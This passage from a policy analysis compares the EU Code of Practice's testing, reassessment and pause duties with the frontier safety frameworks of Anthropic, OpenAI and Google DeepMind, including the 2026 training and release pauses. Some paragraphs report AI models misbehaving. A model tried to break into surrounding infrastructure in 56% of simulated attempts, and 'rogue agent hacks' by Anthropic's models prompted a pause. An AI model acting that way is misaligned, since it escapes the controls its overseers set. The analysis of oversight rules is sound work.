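| Google DeepMind | None | Where appropriate | An internal governance body |
| Anthropic | None | Not required | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for relevant decisions |

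None of the three company frameworks sets a minimum testing time or requires outside testers for every major release. The Code doesn't set a minimum either, but it goes further than all three on outside testing.

### What outside testers got in practice

Companies have often used outside testers without a rule that required it. The Future of Life Institute collected details for the same eight models, partly from a survey of the developers. For three of them, it reported the longest period of continuous access that any one outside evaluator had before release:

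| Model | Longest access | Compared with 20 business days (four weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | More than two weeks, up to three | Shorter |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than three weeks, up to five | Could be shorter or longer |
| Grok-4 | More than five weeks | Longer |

These are the longest periods, so other evaluators may have had less time. The UK AI Security Institute got access to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

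OpenAI gave its outside evaluators the least time of the three companies, but it named nine groups and gave some of them a helpful-only version of the model. xAI and Google DeepMind gave theirs more time but did not name them. At Google DeepMind, the evaluators chose their own methods and gave their data to the company, whose experts rated how severe the problems were and wrote the reports. This might not qualify as independent evaluation under the Code, which requires evaluators to be free from the company's control when they reach their conclusions.

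OpenAI had the final say on which of its evaluators' findings went into the system card, although METR published its own full report. Under the Code, the AI Office should receive the evaluators' reports themselves where available, so it may learn more than the public does.

In 2025, some safety documents also came out after the model's release, or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card, a document similar to a system card, in April. xAI released Grok-4 in July and published its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

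The AI Act's duties did not yet apply to any of these releases. If they had, and the companies had followed the Code, the AI Office would have received a Model Report for each systemic-risk model no later than 15 business days after release. The public might still have had to wait, because the Code sets no date for the public summary and requires one only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

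By 2026, the documents also showed that it had become hard to draw a firm conclusion from the tests. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. But it wrote in the system card that crossing the threshold was increasingly difficult to rule out, and said that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. That was one reason for the separate report on sabotage.

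OpenAI is generally more cautious in such cases. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. With Astra, OpenAI reached its preliminary finding on cyber capabilities after a few days of evaluations, along with expert assessments, but needed nearly four more weeks to confirm it. A company that had planned only a week of testing would have reached its launch date before confirming the finding.

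## Reassessment after release

A model's risks can change after release when its developer updates it or users find new ways around its safeguards. The Code requires reassessment both after certain events and at fixed intervals. Anthropic relies mostly on a regular schedule, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly retest when a model changes.

### What reopens an assessment

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". It must also repeat the full assessment. Samwald and colleagues list five examples of such grounds:

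- a condition has occurred that the signatory's own report named as one that would invalidate the justification;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training or more inference compute;
- people use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different systems;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
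- better test methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

A model can need reassessment even if its developer has not changed it. For example, researchers might publish a technique that raises its score on a set of hacking exercises from 30% to 55%, which would show that the model was more capable at release than its Model Report suggested. An incident at another company can also be grounds for reassessment, because a "similar model" may belong to a competitor.

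If a signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version. If something else triggers the reassessment, the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the trigger, but the Code doesn't specify a number of days.

To notice such grounds, the signatory has to monitor the model from its release until its withdrawal from the market. It might collect user feedback, pay people who report flaws, or search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, to that version's written reasoning if available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally cannot delay their publications for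 more than 30 business days. It doesn't have to provide this access for a particular risk if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with respect to that risk.

### The six-month update

Signatories must also give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. This update requires a full assessment too. There are three exceptions:

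- the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report;
- the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

The fixed date helps when a model changes gradually. A company might improve a model slightly every three weeks and reasonably decide each time that the improvement was too small to require an update. After six months it would have made eight such improvements. The first exception would not apply, because it requires no change at all rather than no material change. The company would have to make the update unless another exception applied, for example because the model still counted as similarly safe or safer.

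### Incidents and the yearly review

Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines, which run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory must send a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental-rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment. These deadlines apply even if the signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model led to the harm. It must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

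If a company learns on 3 March that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network, its first incident report is due by 8 March. If the attack undermines the company's safety justification, it must also update its Model Report, but only within a "reasonable" time. The AI Office could therefore know about the attack for weeks before it learns from the updated Model Report whether the company still considers the model's risks acceptable.

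The signatory must also review the Safety and Security Framework itself at least every 12 months after release. The review must assess whether the framework's procedures are adequate for the signatory's models, including how it expects to develop and use them over the next year, and whether the signatory has followed those procedures. The review must happen sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own compliance, has been or will be materially undermined. A major change in how it develops models could be such a ground. The signatory carries out the review itself and must send the AI Office any resulting update to the framework, but the Code does not require it to send the review.

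### A model released in February

Take a model that a signatory releases on 1 February 2027. On 17 May the signatory gives it much stronger tool use, and on 26 July it releases a more capable successor. Ignoring public holidays, the main dates are:

| Date | Event or duty |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Release; the first Model Report is due and monitoring begins |
| 14 May | The company finishes the new assessment and confirms the updated report |
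| 17 May | Customers get the stronger tools |
| 21 May | Last day to give the AI Office the update |
| 26 July | The successor's release; its own Model Report is due |
| 1 August | Six months after the first release; no update is due |
| 21 November | Next six-month date, if the older model is still among the company's most capable |
| 1 February 2028 | Last day for the yearly framework review |

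The first Model Report is due by release, but an update is due within five business days of being confirmed. The AI Office could therefore receive the May update four days after customers get the new tools. The good-faith delay also applies to updates, so the full version could arrive as late as 11 June.

The May update also removes the August deadline, assuming the six months run from the last report. The Code does not state this, but the first exception also measures change from the last report. The November deadline then ceases to apply on 26 July if the successor leaves the older model outside the group of most capable models. Whether it does may be unclear, since "amongst their most capable" can include more than one model. For instance, an older model that was still the company's best at biology might remain in the group.

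Without the May upgrade, but with enough small changes to rule out the first exception, whether an update was due on 1 August would have depended on the successor's launch date. If the launch slipped to 20 August, the second exception would still cover the older model, because on 1 August the launch would be less than a month away. If it slipped to 20 September, the exception would not apply and the update would be due.

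After the six-month duty ends, the company must still monitor the older model, report incidents and reassess the model if new evidence undermines its safety case, but there is no longer a fixed date for reassessment. A cheap older model with hundreds of millions of users could go years without its own scheduled reassessment, even though the AI Act treats a model's reach as one source of systemic risk.

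### When OpenAI and Google DeepMind retest

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a review if an updated deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold that the existing safeguards do not address. A significant change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as a new feature, can also require a new review if the earlier reports no longer apply. The framework sets no interval for retesting an unchanged model.

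This trigger is narrower than the Code's. In the example, the model might already have reached OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity in February and had suitable safeguards in place. If the stronger tools made it better at hacking but left it well below Critical, OpenAI's framework might not require another full review. The Code could still require one, because the tools might make a serious attack more likely without moving the model into a new tier.

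Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a further assessment of later versions of a model if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. The May upgrade would probably have qualified. The rule stopped applying when the company retired the model or, as with the Code's six-month duty, deployed a more capable one. Unlike that duty, it set no regular date for reassessment, so a series of small changes could go unassessed.

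### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months, whether or not a model has changed. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It must cover every publicly deployed model and some models that Anthropic uses only internally. For unchanged models, this is stricter than the Code, whose first exception would remove the six-month update.

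However, a model released just after a report's coverage date can wait longer for its first Risk Report. Anthropic published a report on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, so the next one is due by 14 February 2027. A model released on 16 July 2026 might not appear in a Risk Report for almost seven months. Mowshowitz wrote that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

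Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which limits this gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the February Risk Report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's April 2026 analysis covered that model instead. But the rule applies to deploying a model, and it is less clear whether giving an existing model new tools would count.

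Anthropic also promises a third-party review of its procedures about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments, not whether its decisions were sound. The Code's yearly review is broader, covering both whether the framework is adequate and whether the signatory followed it, but signatories carry it out themselves.

### Where the duties overlap

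| Duty | When | Scope | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code: Model Report update | After a material change or new evidence; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Usually one model | AI Office |
| The Code: framework review | At least every 12 months | The signatory's procedures | The signatory |
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Every three to six months | All released models and some internal ones | Public |
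| Anthropic: procedural review | About once a year | Compliance with the policy | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: retesting | When an update could reach a new threshold, or earlier reports no longer fit | The updated deployment | Company leadership |
| Google DeepMind: retesting | When a later version is materially more capable | The new version | Internal governance body |

A company could use much of the same work for a Risk Report and a six-month Model Report update. The Code lets a signatory refer to reports it has already given the AI Office, and cover several models in one Model Report if it can't explain their risk management separately. With good planning, Anthropic could run one round of tests for both documents.

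The Code and Anthropic's policy cover only some of the same topics. Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports to cover chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. The Code also requires signatories to assess large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic can include these in a Risk Report, but its policy does not require it to.

A report on the whole company can reveal problems that a report on one model might miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted about eleven months, until April 2026. The gap may have affected several models, so it makes sense to examine it at company level. But a company-wide report can give individual models little space. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concentrated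 on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and covered the other models in a short separate part.

The intended reader also affects what a report can contain. The AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Anthropic removes some sensitive material from its public Risk Reports but gives the full text to its board and at least 200 employees. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The public statement was accurate, but because of the redactions, readers could not tell how close the company was to its threshold of two.

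METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The review came out on 5 November, twelve weeks after Anthropic's report. Outsiders could read it, whereas the AI Office's discussions with a company about a Model Report may never become public.

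Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current models. Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic's rules for analyses between Risk Reports did not clearly require one, because they concern individual models.

It is also unclear whether the finding means that the next Risk Report must be externally reviewed. For a significantly redacted report, this depends on whether it covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have crossed it. But Anthropic's listed plans for when it meets the threshold include Risk Reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

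## What an unacceptable result stops

A test halfway through training changes little if the company has to act on the result only at release. The company can finish training a dangerous model and keep it for months, while employees use it and outsiders try to steal it. A bad result has more effect if it can also halt training or restrict internal use. Measure 4.2 of the Code covers both, but the Code sets no date during training by which the company must make the judgement that would require it to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set different conditions for stopping. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work.

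### What Measure 4.2 requires

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that has not judged the systemic risks acceptable must take appropriate measures before it proceeds with development, release or use. The same applies if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable.

Samwald and colleagues list some of these measures. The signatory must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. The only stop that the Code describes in any detail concerns the market, and the list does not mention halting a training run or ending employees' access to a model. But the list opens with "in particular", so it is not exhaustive, and the general duty still covers development and use.

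A model can reach a high risk tier without breaching Measure 4.2. The signatory writes its own acceptance criteria, which can allow a very capable model if the safeguards are strong enough. A stop under the measure would therefore usually last until better safeguards are ready.

The duty to act on foreseeable risks can give a company time to prepare. Take the 100-day training run from the earlier example, which uses the same amount of compute each day, and suppose the company tests the model at each doubling. The model solves 33% of a set of hacking exercises on day 16 and 40% on day 32, a gain of seven points per doubling. The next risk tier starts at 60%, and the company keeps a safety margin of ten points, so it needs stronger safeguards once the score reaches 50%. If the trend continues, that takes another 10 ÷ 7 doublings, and the model gets there on day

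32 × 2^(10/7) ≈ 86.

On day 32 the company can predict the problem 54 days ahead. If it builds the safeguards in that time, it may not have to stop. But the Code does not define "soon", so the company could argue that 54 days is too far off to count. Two test scores are also weak evidence of a trend, and a new stage of training could bring the date forward.

### A judgement without a date

Measure 4.2 depends on a judgement that is part of the full assessment, which is not due until release. A company could argue that it need not make that judgement while a model is still training. The rule on development would then have no effect until most of the development was over.

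The wording of the measure counts against this argument. The duty to act applies if the risks "are not determined to be acceptable", which literally includes the risks of a model that nobody has judged yet. That reading goes too far because it would forbid all training, but the company's argument would make the word "development" almost meaningless. As with internal use, the workable answer is to make an interim judgement based on the evidence so far.

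Other parts of the Code support an interim judgement. The Model Report must describe how the signatory decided to proceed with development, as well as with release and use, so a company that never made such a decision would have nothing to describe. The recitals call for every measure to be read in light of its purpose. They also invoke the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. A company that continued a run after an alarming result, on the grounds that its assessment was incomplete, would be relying on the uncertainty that the principle is meant to cover.

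Escalating to a full assessment during training narrows the gap further, because the result would bind the company. But the signatory decides when to escalate, and the Code does not require it to stop training during the assessment. If the company in the example starts a full assessment on day 32 and gives its testers 20 business days, it gets the results around day 60. If training continues until then, the compute used nearly doubles, from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The assessed checkpoint would then be four weeks out of date, although the company could allow for this in its safety margin.

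On balance, a signatory that sees clear signs of unacceptable risk during training has a duty to act on them. That duty is hard to verify, because the AI Office receives the signatory's account of its decision around the time of release, too late to affect the training run. Unless the Office asks earlier, it may not know that the signatory had a decision to make. A signatory could solve much of this problem by stating in its Safety and Security Framework which results pause a run and who can restart it.

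### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy was more explicit about training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the system of AI Safety Levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

Such a commitment can lead a company to work on safeguards sooner, even if it never stops anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, lists among the original goals a "forcing function", meaning pressure on developers to work urgently on safeguards. If a company has promised to stop at a threshold unless its security improves, and expects to reach that threshold in March, it has a strong reason to hire security engineers the previous autumn.

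Version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow AI development without help from regulators.

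Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even teams backed by leading states could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans at that capability level include experimental security projects, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Anthropic can carry out all of these plans and still fall short of the industry-wide recommendation, and its policy would not then require it to stop.

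Anthropic makes a binding promise to delay development and deployment if it has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. The delay must last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if it still lacks that argument. Other commitments apply when Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are following the recommendations too. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

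Anthropic must also follow a stricter procedure if it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report must explain how the comparison affected the decision, and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the reasoning easier to criticise but do not stop the model from going ahead.

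Many critics regard the change as a broken promise. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else has already released one. He reports that some outsiders now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless, and asks why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens.

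A company that keeps a promise to stop may reduce the risk from its own models but lose customers to a less careful rival. The old commitment was still valuable because it was meant to hold when keeping it became expensive. Anthropic dropped it before the situation it feared had arisen, so it never tested whether competitors would have followed its example.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that job candidates who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice led other companies to take more interest in that practice. If this happens with safety research and transparency, it could also happen with pauses. Amodei thinks the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the field, which gives the company a reason not to fall behind.

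Anthropic has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so for models the Code covers, it is still bound by a condition on development that its own policy no longer contains. Measure 4.2 makes no exception for what competitors do, and a signatory that tried to introduce one through its acceptance criteria would have to justify it to the AI Office. Under its policy, Anthropic will deal with stricter legal requirements in separate documents.

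### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to the Code because it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. If OpenAI lacks these safeguards, it has to slow or stop development until they are ready.

OpenAI also has an exception for competitors' releases, announced with version 2 of its framework in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

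OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards until a rival's conduct gives it grounds to relax them, whereas Anthropic doesn't have to follow its industry-wide standards until it has a clear lead or can be confident that its rivals meet them. The most likely case is a close race with uncertain information, in which OpenAI's rule still applies and Anthropic's probably does not.

Google DeepMind ties its decisions to deployment, which means external release and, for some models, large-scale internal use. When a test during training shows that a model has reached a critical level, the company develops safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, but it makes the formal decision only when it wants to deploy the model.

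| Rules | Effect of a bad result on training | Effect on release | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | No further development unless the signatory judges the risks acceptable; no fixed date for that judgement | No release until a full assessment finds the risks acceptable | No exception in Measure 4.2 |
| Anthropic | Delay required if it clearly leads with a model that can automate research | The same | Binding delays depend on them |
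| OpenAI | Safeguards required at Critical | No release at High or Critical without sufficient safeguards | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards and further assessment | No release until an internal body accepts the risk | It considers models that others have released |

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for overlapping reasons. It first stopped work after the breach at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The finding on Astra's cyber capabilities came later.

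| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI stops running frontier models in its research clusters if they can execute code or reach the internet |
| In the following weeks | It pauses some frontier reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | It announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security requirements |
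| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |

The Preparedness Framework required at least part of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". The rule applies to Critical models, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might be one. If it had waited for confirmation, the affected work could have continued for another 25 days under weaker controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

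OpenAI's framework accounts for the stricter treatment of Astra better than it accounts for the two-week pause or the decision to hold back larger runs for future versions of the model. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach and used the time to isolate its training systems better, extend its monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back the larger runs while it set higher safety and security standards for their training environment. It also wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour, and acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

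OpenAI restarted training on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating. Its rules allow training to continue under such a rating if it meets a set standard, and OpenAI itself decides when that standard has been met. Some of its evidence was encouraging. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding infrastructure in 56% of attempts when it ran without its usual safeguards, whereas Astra never did. But the test used a simulated environment, and Astra may behave differently in a long training run.

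Measure 4.2 could also have required a pause. OpenAI has signed the Code, and a signatory has good reason to foresee unacceptable risk from a model that might be able to attack well-protected systems on its own. Whether the measure applied depends on the criteria in OpenAI's full Safety and Security Framework and on how far the company's existing safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI doesn't mention the Code in any of its three posts on Astra.

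Anthropic at first said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a similar step, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that the company had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its own models. Its policy contained no trigger for such a pause and stated only that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even in situations that its commitments did not cover.

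### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Its misuse classifiers, automated filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Employees could make only limited use of it while Anthropic continued testing and improved its monitoring.

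Reports of the announcement differ on what the six-week figure refers to. CyberScoop applies it to the model's release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that Anthropic delayed the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to better protect its parameters against theft and improve its alignment. The passages CyberScoop quotes on release and internal use give no number of weeks, so the figure probably refers to the training delay. Anthropic could extend that delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

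These steps came less than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before its stock market debut. The policy's text does not support the conclusion that meeting the threshold required the pause. The plans it lists for that threshold cover security, monitoring, testing and reporting, but do not include a halt to training or release.

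Anthropic's promise about what it will do when it is in the lead is the most plausible source of a duty to delay. The promise also covers a model that Anthropic will imminently develop, and Anthropic's finding, as Zinner reported, rested partly on future models, so the first condition may have been met. The second condition requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That evidence would be hard to find only three months after OpenAI released a model it rated Critical for cyberattacks and slowed even larger training runs.

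The policy does not explain the release pause either. It commits Anthropic to keeping its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first generation of them. Amodei complained that the current classifiers fell short of what more capable models need, which is a higher standard. He called Anthropic's steps voluntary and unilateral, and Nolan reports him saying that the decision was proactive and did not respond to an incident. The company's rules therefore allowed each of these steps but, as far as the published text shows, did not require any of them.

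The Code might have required more. If Anthropic's assessment for the EU found that better classifiers were needed to make a new model's risks acceptable, Measure 4.2 would have barred the release until the classifiers were ready. The limits on internal use and the delay to training could fall under the same measure. Only Anthropic and the AI Office have the unredacted criteria needed to check this.

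Anthropic's November decision complicates the case for never acting alone. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had interpreted the company's prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, apart from admitting outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic accepted a six-week delay, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. The delay shows that a leading developer can postpone some work without waiting for its rivals to agree. It does not show that a company could sustain a year-long stop, and one day's share price is a poor measure of competitive position.

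Amodei also wants a rule that would bind everyone. He proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. He would rather legislation block the training and deployment of models that lack adequate safeguards than limit the computing power used for AI research, because the first approach rewards companies for making their technology safer. CyberScoop reports that he suggested a US federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted, whereas under the Code the signatory makes that decision first.

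Anthropic may soon have a more definite rule of its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap promises a policy framework on the speed of AI development by that date. For now, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he doesn't name a test result that would lead it to that conclusion.

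## Whether companies changed their timing because of the Code

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026, but neither cited the Code as its reason. OpenAI cited its own framework and the Hugging Face breach, and Amodei called Anthropic's delays voluntary. The Code could still have changed more routine matters, such as how often a company tests a model or updates a report. Observers disagree about how much the Code added to what companies already did.

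### How much the Code added

When the Code came out in July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that the safety chapter's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices" (CSET, 2025). It cited reviews of companies' risk management, which found that almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept. In one review, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive tests for abilities linked to dangers such as bioterrorism.

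Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during its drafting, reached a similar conclusion in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), noting that no company framework at the time fully covered all four risks that the Code specifies. For example, Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. He added that companies usually compared test scores with capability thresholds, whereas the Code requires them to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

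GovAI puts more weight on continuity because it regards the company frameworks as a foundation for the EU rules. OpenAI describes its own compliance similarly. When it published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies relevant parts of it.

These accounts are compatible because GovAI describes where the rules came from, while CSET compares them with what most companies were doing. A rule can copy the best developer's practice and still require a lot from the others. CSET's evidence also concerned thresholds and the quality of tests, and a company could improve both without testing any earlier. CSET described the Code's main process as one that companies carry out around major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update.

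CSET identified one benefit that depends on timing. Because a company must define its risk tiers in advance, it cannot quietly raise its tolerance just before a launch. A signatory can still revise its tiers later, but it must leave a record that the AI Office can read, which is more than most voluntary policies offered.

Some companies thought the Code was too demanding. Meta refused to sign it, and AI Frontiers reports that 46 technology chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company could have reason to oppose the Code even if it mostly matched existing practice, because companies can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever they like but cannot rewrite a legal duty. Meta promises in its framework to halt development in some cases, and its complaint about legal uncertainty suggests that it objected partly to a regulator interpreting such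 promises.

Others thought the Code required too little. Papadatos broadly supported it but objected that companies still decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. By contrast, the US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the rules leave developers so much discretion that their test results are hard to compare. It also finds that regulators can see little of how companies respond to worrying results before and after deployment.

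Papadatos also doubted that the fines would deter companies whose spending far exceeds their revenue. The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of sales (0.03 × 365). A developer that expected to gain more than that from an early launch might accept the risk of a fine. It would have much more to lose from an order to withdraw the model from the EU market.

### OpenAI's document for the Code

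OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework about nine weeks before the Commission could start fining model providers. Some of the timing commitments in it restate OpenAI's existing policy, while others appear only in this document:

| Commitment | Origin | Compared with the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations before deployment | Preparedness Framework | The Code requires a full assessment to stricter standards |
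| Lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points | The Code | Optional for OpenAI, compulsory under the Code |
| Updated Model Report when the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | The Code, though OpenAI already reviewed some changes | Similar |
| Decision every six months on whether to update the Model Report | The Code | The Code requires the update itself, with exceptions |
| Review of the framework at least every 12 months | The Code and Californian law | Similar |
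| Publication of material changes within 30 days | Californian law | The Code requires a copy for the AI Office within five business days |

The six-month decision is the clearest addition. The Preparedness Framework has no interval for retesting an unchanged model, and California's law has no six-month rule, so the six-month timing almost certainly comes from the Code. OpenAI applies it only to models subject to the AI Act.

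But OpenAI's version is looser than the Code's. The Code's exception for unchanged models applies only if a model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed at all. OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" the report, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". If small improvements raised a model's score on a set of hacking exercises from 52% to 54% in six months, the Code's exception would not apply, but OpenAI could call the change immaterial and leave the report as it was.

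The wording on lighter-touch evaluations is even weaker, as OpenAI writes only that it "may from time to time" run them. The public version of its Safety and Security Framework does not commit OpenAI to any tests during training, and it includes no forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier. The full version could contain a firm schedule.

This is surprising because OpenAI gives a good reason for testing repeatedly. It treats a single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompts may later reveal more. A company that takes this view should expect its results to go out of date even if the model stays the same.

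Most of OpenAI's risk tiers reuse its existing thresholds, but it wrote provisional ones where the Code required more. For biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers use nearly the same words as the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The tiers for loss of control are newer, and OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

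Manipulation is the best test case for whether a new legal duty led to earlier assessment. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework three months before the final Code made assessing manipulation compulsory, and the topic returned only in the legal document. OpenAI still prefers to monitor for manipulation after release, so the Code restored the risk to OpenAI's written commitments but did not clearly lead to earlier assessment.

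### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

GovAI notes that Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its main policy, to meet its statutory obligations.

The separation probably exists mainly because the two kinds of document have different purposes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers the risks that the company considers potentially catastrophic, and much of it is recommendations for the whole industry. The law sets its own list of risks. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped nuclear and radiological risks and its references to cyber operations, but the Code requires Anthropic to assess all of these before releasing a model, so Anthropic could not rely on the policy alone to show that it does so.

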